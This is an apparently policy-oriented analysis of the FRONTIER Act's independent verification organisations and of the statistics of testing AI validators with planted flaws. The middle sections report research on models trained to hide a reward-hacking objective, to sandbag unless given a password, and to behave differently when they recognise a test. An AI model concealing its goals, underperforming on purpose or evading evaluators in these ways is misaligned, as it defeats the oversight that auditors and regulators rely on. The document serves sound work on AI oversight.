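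The applicant must also demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole, whereas California requires independence only from the company under assessment. The regulations must include reporting on the IVO's funding and revenue, and "self-audit requirements" for its staff and leadership. It is unclear what independence means for an organisation whose clients are all AI developers. The Under Secretary could forbid IVOs to own shares in developers or sell them other services, but could hardly forbid them to earn money from the industry without finding them another source of funds. King expects former engineers at the big AI companies to set up and work for IVOs, and these engineers may have shares in their old employers or hope to return to them. A strict rule against such ties would shrink an already small pool of experts.

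### One assessment, from report to filing

Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the regulations took six months and the first licence took another six, a developer could wait until two years after enactment to hire an IVO. The first report might not arrive until six months after that.

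Once hired, the IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO must disclose any material limit on what it could see. A senior member of the IVO signs the report and certifies that the report is accurate and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflict of interest.

Suppose an IVO finishes a report on 1 March and finds that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak.

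- **1 March:** The IVO sends the report, with its recommended corrections, to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously.
- **By 15 March:** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. It has 14 days.
- **By 22 March:** The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. It has seven days from receiving the developer's reply.
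- **By 31 March:** The developer files its own report with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's main concerns and its opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. It has 30 days from receiving the assessment.

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time prevents the developer from withholding unfavorable findings or requesting changes to the final text before officials see it. An IVO could still show its client a draft beforehand, which the regulations would have to address.

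An IVO's duties also continue between reports. If new information convinces it that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. This could happen when a model has an ability that nobody tested for, or when the developer has misdescribed its corrections. If the IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are a crime.

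No clause in section 5, which covers IVOs, orders a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for denying the IVO access or failing to file its response, but the response could say that it intends to do very little. The Under Secretary would then receive the IVO's opinion that the plan was inadequate, and the developer could keep selling the model unless the risk was imminent. As drafted, the assessment is mainly a way to inform the government and embarrass the developer, though the bill does instruct the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might require developers to act even when the risk is not imminent.

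The Under Secretary can also order extra assessments at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, to check whether the developer has made the corrections, or to follow up on a significant change in risk. Reproducing an IVO's findings, or back-checking, is the bill's most direct safeguard against an IVO that approves developers without real scrutiny. IVOs and developers must keep the unredacted reports and supporting material for five years and show them to officials on request, so a second team could work from them. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of back-checks or require a different IVO to do them. If the original IVO repeated its own work, the Under Secretary would learn little about whether its methods were sound.

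Outsiders would see much less. The developer can redact trade secrets, safeguards and security-sensitive details from the public report, although federal and state attorneys general can challenge excessive redactions. The Under Secretary's copies are exempt from freedom of information requests.

### What "acceptable" means

An IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Unlike SB 813, the bill states an outcome, which is what Hadfield and Clark wanted from government, but someone still has to work out what that outcome means in numbers.

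Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help terrorists kill a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. At $10 million a life, that is $10 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the model is acceptable. Now suppose the IVO puts the chance at 1 in 400. The expected loss becomes 2,500 lives, or $25 billion, and the model is unacceptable. Both estimates are guesses about an event that has never happened, and no existing test could distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from a chance of 1 in 400.

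The bill doesn't require this arithmetic. An IVO could give extra weight to very large disasters, or refuse to put a price on lives. Two IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a technical mistake. The bill also doesn't assign anyone to estimate the benefits. The developer will have the most detailed forecasts of how customers will use its model, and it has a strong incentive to make them optimistic. The Under Secretary could reduce these problems by prescribing a common method in the minimum requirements for assessments.

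The definition also has a more basic flaw, which a common method would not fix. Under the developer's risk estimate in the example, the model's benefits outweigh its risk, so it is acceptable even if a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of an attack and prevent an expected $5 billion in losses. The more valuable a model is, the more danger it can pose and still be acceptable. Most people would expect a developer to take a cheap precaution against mass death however profitable its model was. An IVO could still recommend the safeguard, but would struggle to call it necessary under the bill's definition.

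### Losing a licence, and being sued

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its plan was materially misleading, that the IVO departed seriously from the plan, lost its independence or broke its duties under section 5, or that technology has made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. The California legislature removed this kind of results-based ground from SB 813. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence before anybody was hurt if a back-check showed that the safeguards on a model it had verified were never good enough.

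An IVO can keep its licence if it proves that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make them. In the March example, the IVO would meet this test if the safeguards failed because the developer ignored its advice. If the developer made every recommended correction and the safeguards still failed, the IVO would lose its licence, even if no other expert would have given better advice. Connecticut's rule is fairer because it requires a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. The federal rule also gives IVOs a reason to fill their reports with warnings in case one turns out to matter. Requiring adequate corrections limits this, because an IVO can't defend itself with a vague warning.

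An IVO faces almost no penalty other than losing its licence. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, and it protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. If a model that a licensed IVO has assessed causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the IVO for negligence, however careless it was. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other countermeasures in public health emergencies. It requires, among other things, an intention to achieve a wrongful purpose. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed its duties under section 5 and the regulations has not committed wilful misconduct.

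The exception doesn't cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the model then caused a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of equipment but injured nobody, the equipment's owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

There is a practical case for giving IVOs some protection, because a catastrophe could easily cost more than any of them owns, and few organisations would enter the business if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity goes far beyond capping damages, and it removes one of the usual reasons for a validator to be careful. Notified bodies in the European Union, by contrast, must carry liability insurance. The bill gives developers no comparable protection. Ball and the early drafters of SB 813 offered developers a safe harbour in return for hiring a validator, but the FRONTIER Act makes hiring one compulsory, so developers need no such incentive.

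### Who pays the IVO?

Section 5 requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO. In ordinary usage that means choosing and paying one, but the section doesn't settle the matter and includes no rule about fees. A developer may not pay its compliance auditor according to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Oddly, the bill has no equivalent prohibitions for IVOs, although their judgement is more subjective and therefore easier to influence.

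The bill leaves conflicts of interest and the transparency of funding to the Under Secretary's regulations. These could copy the rules for auditors, and probably will. They could probably also limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. Unless the regulations change who chooses and pays the IVO, the FRONTIER Act will use the client-pays model by default. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs and on anything that threatens their independence from the industry.

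### The earlier draft and the companies' proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer proposal. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft already included IVOs and the idea of acceptable risk mitigation. It would have written CAISI into law and given it a role in the IVO scheme, with $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029, as King notes.

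The freeze on state laws drew most of the criticism. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier safety parts as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower limit on state laws and a new Under Secretary in place of CAISI. Obernolte has pursued CAISI's legal status in a separate bill, which the House Science Committee approved in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

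The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *US Federal*, had listed among its main features. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model. But an engineer who knew that a developer had hidden test results from its IVO might have no such incident to report, and the bill would not protect them from being fired. The omission is serious because an IVO can only assess the evidence it knows about.

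OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never before endorsed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the evaluator would publish its own assessment, including any disagreement about the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the IVO's report after redacting it, and the IVO need not give its own estimate alongside the developer's. Anthropic's proposal would therefore make disagreements easier for the public to see, though the FRONTIER Act does more to inform the government because officials receive each report at the same time as the developer.

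### Support, objections and prospects

Many AI policy groups welcomed the bill, often with reservations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected supportive statements in *What They're Saying*, where Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting flaws and expecting it to be hard to pass. He had earlier called the Great American AI Act "net-negative as written". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, values the insight the FRONTIER Act would give into how developers use their models internally. Fathom also supports the bill.

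The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The July text would not do this. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and it doesn't delay the ban until federal audits begin. King describes the ban as applying to new state rules, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. If the summary is right, Illinois could lose its audit requirement a year or more before any federal audit took place. SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot would probably survive, because neither requires developers to hire a validator.

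Another objection concerns the evidence available to validators. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill gives IVOs access to a developer's records but has no general rule on which records the developer must create. If a company decided in a meeting to ignore a worrying test result and nobody took notes, an IVO arriving five months later would have to rely on people's memories.

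The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and its Science committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

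Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would do the testing themselves. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Trahan has dropped the most disputed part of the July bill, which would have done so. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so they may choose their auditors before Congress decides what an auditor must prove.

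H.R. 9925 will almost certainly expire first, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. A member would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committees would start again. Democrats will control both chambers, which should help Trahan, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised version.

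## How can a government test whether a validator finds real problems?

The most direct way is to give the validator a mix of sound AI models and models in which officials have planted flaws, then count how many it judges correctly. With about 40 planted flaws, officials could usually tell a validator that finds 90% of them from one that finds 70%. But a validator could do worse work for a paying client than it does on the test. None of the American laws passed so far requires such a test, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't either.

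### Credentials and performance

The licensing plan in the FRONTIER Act covers a validator's credentials, such as staff qualifications and written methods, but not its performance, meaning how often it reaches the right answer.

Much of the advice on trusting validators concerns credentials. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends a shared framework of skills, professional standards, public registers and regular assessments of competence. A government can check most of these before a validator has done any work. They also cover things that no flaw-finding exercise would measure, such as whether a firm will discipline staff who misbehave.

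Officials can judge skill from a credential only if the people who hold it find more flaws than the people who don't, and nobody knows whether that is true of AI validators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work, and that people with impressive LinkedIn profiles may never have done any. Brown would start by building an accreditation system, but Brown also says that no hard standard defines sufficient testing, so an accreditor would have much the same difficulty as the clients. Performance tests could show whether firms with a credential find more flaws. If firms with a particular certificate found 85% of planted flaws and other firms found 50%, officials would have a reason to rely on the certificate when they had no time for a test.

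### Looking for planted flaws

In a seeded test, officials train a flaw into a model, confirm that the model has it, and hand the model to a validator that doesn't know what the flaw is. AI researchers call this an auditing game.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a problem planted in a language model. They trained the model to pursue "reward hacking", which means earning a good score in training by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task well, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from the 2025 paper is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to conceal its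 objective in its answers may still reveal it when writing as the user.

The exercise shows that people can find a flaw that a model has learned to hide, even if they don't know in advance what it is. It is much weaker evidence of how good any of the teams were. They all examined the same model, so the result may depend heavily on that one flaw. Three successes out of four are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The organisers included no harmless models, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms.

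*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with added harmless decoys, in which the investigators did badly. "Sandbagging" is when a model hides its abilities during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, trained five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the hidden ability was there. The other three performed normally. As decoys, the team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

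A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It identified one of the two sandbaggers but also wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The organisers then gave it another 80 person-hours and let it retrain the models. It found the other sandbagger, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Taylor and colleagues warn that they couldn't estimate a detection rate because they had too few models and only one investigating team. Their rules are still a good template for a government. To win, the investigators had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each harmless model. They also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear. The evidence rule matters because a developer can't fix a flaw based only on a validator's hunch.

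AuditBench is a much larger set of test models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could submit ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess. Averaged across its tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest, with the same behaviours in both. Officials could therefore make the same validator look good or bad by changing how they plant the flaws. A score is most useful for comparing validators that have taken the same test, and a pass mark makes sense only for a particular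 set of models.

Officials would also need new models for each round, since a team that has learned the answers can't take the test again.

Testing a compliance audit requires a different kind of planted flaw. Officials could invent a developer whose safety framework promises to hold back any model that scores above 50 on a biological weapons test. They could then hide evidence in several hundred pages of records that a model scored 56 and went on sale anyway. This would probably cost far less than retraining a model, and officials without much technical skill could do it.

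### How many flaws are enough?

Suppose a validator finds 18 of 20 planted flaws. Its observed detection rate is 90%, but a different set of 20 flaws might have given a different result. The 95% binomial confidence interval for its true rate is 68% to 99%, so the validator could be missing almost no flaws or nearly a third of them.

Suppose a government wants to license validators that detect 90% of flaws and reject those that detect 70%. If it tests validators on only 20 flaws, no pass mark will separate the two groups well.

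| Planted flaws | Needed to pass | Chance that a 70% validator passes | Chance that a 90% validator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 4% | 32% |
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 4% |
| 41 | 34 | 5% | 5% |

With 41 flaws, both kinds of mistake become rare. Comparing two validators takes more flaws, because chance affects both scores. Officials would need to give each validator about 62 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that finds 90% of flaws and one that finds 70%, at the usual 5% significance level.

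These figures assume the trials are independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so a validator with a good test for flattery would get credit for it four times. An overall score can also hide a weakness in one area. If officials spread 20 flaws evenly over four kinds of risk, a validator that found all five biological flaws could still have a true detection rate as low as 48% for that kind. The FRONTIER Act would license an IVO to assess every catastrophic risk in the bill, so officials would need around 41 flaws for each risk to be equally sure about all of them.

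Testing a validator on 41 flawed models and 41 sound ones would take one person about a year and a half for a single area of risk, based on the 32 person-hours per model that Taylor and colleagues gave their investigators in the main round. Officials could spread the trials over several years and add up the results. They could also let validators use AI agents for much of the searching, as many presumably would in their real work.

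### How many approvals would be wrong?

A hospital deciding whether to buy an approved system cares less about the validator's detection rate than about the chance that this particular approval is a false pass. That chance also depends on how common flaws are and on how often the validator rejects sound systems. If *c* is the share of systems with a serious flaw, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

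share of false passes among approvals = *c*(1 − *d*) / [*c*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of all systems that are flawed and pass. The denominator adds the share that are sound and pass. The table applies the formula to 1,000 systems.

| Systems with a flaw | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flawed systems approved | Sound systems approved | False passes among approvals |
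|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 10 | 450 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 150 | 450 | 25% |

The same 90% validator is wrong in about one approval in 80 when flaws are rare, and in one in ten when half of all systems are flawed. If half of all systems were flawed and a validator detected only 22.2% of flaws, as the AuditBench agent did on the hardest models, 46% of its approvals would be false passes, compared with 50% if it approved every system.

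False alarms matter too. In the third row, the validator rejects 450 sound systems, whose developers would have good reason to complain. A validator could also reach a perfect detection rate by failing every system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together or not at all.

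Officials can estimate how common flaws are among a validator's clients. If a seeded test shows that the validator detects 90% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of sound systems, and it fails 26% of its clients, then about 20% of those clients have a flaw, because (26 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.2. The estimate is only as accurate as the rates measured in the test, and it assumes that the validator reports what it finds. Officials also need to know how many clients the validator failed, which California's SB 813 doesn't require it to disclose.

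### Several validators, one system

Laboratories already take proficiency tests. An organiser sends portions of one sample, such as water with a known amount of lead in it, to many laboratories and compares each result with the right answer. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), requires organisers to plan the statistics in advance, check that the samples are uniform and stable, and handle appeals. The 2023 edition covers all kinds of bodies that judge whether something meets a standard, so an organiser could apply it to AI validators.

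Uniform samples are easy to arrange in AI because every validator can receive an exact copy of the same model. Establishing the right answer is harder. Officials know it when they have planted the flaw themselves, but nobody knows exactly how much a real frontier model would help a novice make a toxin. An organiser could instead score validators against the average of their answers, but a validator that found a danger all the others had missed would then get the worst score, because its answer would be furthest from the average.

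ISO/IEC also separates tests of a laboratory from tests of a method, because the laboratories in a method test must already be competent. In AI, neither the methods nor the validators have a proven record. If five validators examined one model and reported figures from 2% to 40% for the share of attacks that got past its safeguards, officials wouldn't know whether the validators or their methods caused the spread. They would at least learn that approvals from these validators can mean quite different things.

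Agreement is tempting evidence, since five validators that approve a system seem more convincing than one. But they may all share a blind spot. They might rely on the same public tests, hire from the same few laboratories or use the same AI model to do the searching. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, whose verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. The formula behind this is:

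effective number of votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. If nine judges are worth two votes, the correlation is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 votes.

The same correlation would make a second validator's approval weaker evidence. If two validators each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, they both miss the same flaw 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, they both miss it about 5% of the time. The judges in the study were scoring AI models' answers, so the correlation between validators could be quite different. Officials should still ask which models each validator uses before they count two approvals as independent evidence.

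Disagreement between validators can be more informative than agreement, because a flaw that only one validator demonstrates is one the others missed. Suppose validator A finds 12 flaws in a system, validator B finds 10, and six are on both lists. A found six of B's ten, which suggests that A detects about 60% of the flaws. If A's 12 flaws are about 60% of the total, the system has about 20. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method works on real flaws in real systems, but it overestimates the share of flaws that validators detect if both mostly find the easy ones.

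### Predictions and clean records

Officials could also score validators on how well they predict what happens after an approval. Before a developer releases a model, the validator would state, for example, a 20% chance that someone will publish a way around the model's biological safeguards within 90 days. Officials could then calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast scores 0.04 if nobody publishes a way around the safeguards in that time and 0.64 if somebody does. Over many forecasts, a validator gets its best average score by stating the probabilities it believes.

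Connecticut's pilot is already close to this, because its validators set numerical targets that officials can later compare with what happened. But a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a validator forecasts a 60% chance of a breach and the developer then fixes the weakness, the validator gets a bad score for useful advice. To avoid this, officials could score only the forecasts that validators make about the released version after the developer has finished its corrections.

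Scoring a validator's predictions works for events that happen fairly often, such as successful attacks on safeguards, but it is nearly useless for catastrophes. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, a validator that always forecasts zero will score worse than a perfectly informed one by an average of only 0.000001 per forecast, which is too small a difference to detect with any realistic number of forecasts.

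A clean record has the same weakness. Suppose a validator approves *n* systems, each with a probability *p* of causing a disaster. The chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. After 30 approvals without a disaster, the true rate could still be almost one in ten. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 approvals without a disaster, far more approvals than any validator of frontier models is likely to give.

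Even a very long record without an attack might reflect luck rather than skill, because a model with terrible safeguards causes no attack if nobody capable tries to misuse it. Seeded tests avoid this problem because officials know the planted flaws are there. But a validator that found all 20 planted flaws could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, because 20 is a small sample.

### What the validator can see

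A skilled validator with poor access can still miss a serious flaw. In the sandbagging exercise, retraining each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability. A validator that can only send questions to a model and read the replies can't retrain it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves given the auditor's time and access. "Black-box" access means using a model without seeing inside it, "white-box" access includes the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access is in between. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

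| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with some safety filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
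| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
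| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; checks on the computing hardware; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, the auditor still takes most of what the company says on trust.

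Officials should test a validator with the access it will have in its real work. A validator that finds 90% of planted flaws with white-box access might find far fewer with only an ordinary customer's access. California's IVOs get only the access they negotiate with each developer, so a single score may not apply to all of a validator's assessments. The state could license a validator for a particular assurance level and require every report to give the level the validator actually reached. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

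More access doesn't guarantee better results. With an ordinary chat interface, the AuditBench agent identified 35.5% of the hidden behaviours. Its best tool raised this to 58% without examining the model's internals. The tool gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format, which public chatbots don't normally allow. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well, and on the hardest models the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes couldn't separate useful signals from noise, or saw the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. Officials can detect such weaknesses by testing the whole validator, including the staff and tools it would use for a client, but not by checking a list of its equipment.

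### When the test differs from the job

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one specific behaviour changes a small part of it and can leave readable traces, whereas a flaw that develops by accident in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planted flaws could also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it, so investigators couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning, whereas a model that underperforms deliberately without such training might write out its plan.

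Nobody knows which effect is larger, so officials should plant flaws by several methods and treat the resulting detection rate as a rough guide. They should also use recent models, because both exercises relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024 that is far weaker than the systems validators now judge. A government can plant flaws in an open-weight model by itself, but it would need a developer's help to plant one in the developer's latest model.

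Testing validators on seeded models also leaves out much of their job. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can assess a company's flagship product correctly but miss a riskier model the company uses internally. A validator could score perfectly on 41 seeded models without learning to ask what else a developer is running. The invented company records for testing compliance audits could cover some of this if they included hints of a system the developer hadn't mentioned.

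Models can often detect when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The study didn't measure whether models behave differently when they detect a test, and other evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one experiment in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of change had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

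One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That was the right decision, and a seeded test should reward it. Officials could include a model that behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves otherwise. Researchers have trained a model to write code slightly differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A validator without white-box access couldn't use that technique, and its best answer might be that it doesn't know.

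Validators can recognise a test too. A firm that knows officials are testing it will assign its best people and report everything they find. Officials could try to disguise a seeded model as an ordinary client's, but there are few frontier developers, and one of them would have to cooperate. Back-checks of finished audits measure routine effort better, because the validator doesn't know in advance which audit officials will choose.

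Good results also go out of date. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report drawing on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current ways of checking AI systems depend on features that may not last. For example, many of today's models reason in text that people can read. If a validator found most of its planted flaws by reading that text, its score would be weak evidence of how well it would handle a model that reasoned in some other form. A government could make each licence expire after a year unless the validator passed a new test on recent models. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke a licence when technology has made an IVO's methods obsolete, and a falling score would give them evidence of this before the IVO failed on a real model.

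## Why might validators who compete for clients approve too easily?

A validator that reports a serious flaw may lose its client. Approving the system anyway hurts the validator only if someone discovers the mistake. Discovery is unlikely for the rare catastrophes that worry legislators most, so approving a flawed system can be more profitable. Economists developed most of the theory behind this while studying credit rating agencies, which judge how likely an investment is to default and are paid by the companies selling it.

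### How strict validators lose work

Suppose a developer can choose between two licensed validators. Validator A spends three months attacking the developer's new model, finds that its biological safeguards are weak and recommends a fix that delays the release by six weeks. Validator B would have run a standard set of tests in three weeks and approved the model. The next year the developer hires B. Other developers hear about the delay and avoid A too. A then has to make its tests easier or accept having fewer clients.

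Customers don't prevent this because they can't tell that A's approvals are worth more. Neither validator has approved a model that caused a disaster, and neither can list the flaws it missed. Even a developer with a safe model therefore gains little by choosing A. It would pay for the longer examination if customers knew the difference, because passing would then win business.

Nobody in this example has to be dishonest. B's managers may believe their tests are good enough, and there is often no agreed standard to prove them wrong. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether an AI system should pass an audit at 50%, 80%, 81% or some other score. A validator that is unsure whether a system should pass can decide in its client's favour without saying anything false.

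Supporters of validators often compare them with the outside bodies that check other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) backing the FRONTIER Act points out that drug companies don't get the final say on their clinical trials, and that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But an American drug company can't take a rejected application to a competing American regulator, whereas a public company hires and pays its auditor. Under most current proposals, AI developers would also hire and pay their validators, which the Institute for Law & AI calls a key design flaw.

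### Shopping among honest validators

A developer can obtain an undeserved approval by asking several validators and publishing only the most favorable result, even if every validator reports exactly what it finds.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this problem for credit ratings in 2009. In their model, each agency honestly reports an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, with some error. The seller sees several ratings and publishes the most favourable, and buyers fail to allow for the ratings they haven't seen. Published ratings are therefore too high on average, even though the full set of ratings is unbiased. The seller gains most from choosing among ratings when the asset is complex, because agencies disagree more about complex assets than about a simple bond. Adding more agencies makes the problem worse, because it gives the seller more chances to get a high rating.

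The same arithmetic applies to a developer whose model has a serious flaw. The table shows the developer's chance of getting at least one approval if the validators make mistakes independently.

| Validators asked | Each misses 10% of flaws | Each misses 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |

AI validators have no settled methods and will probably disagree often, which puts them nearer the right-hand column. Shared blind spots would reduce the benefit of shopping around, because a second validator would tend to give the same answer as the first. If two validators each miss 10% of flaws, the chance that at least one approves a flawed system is 19% when their mistakes are independent and 15% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.44. This correlation also makes two approvals weaker evidence of safety.

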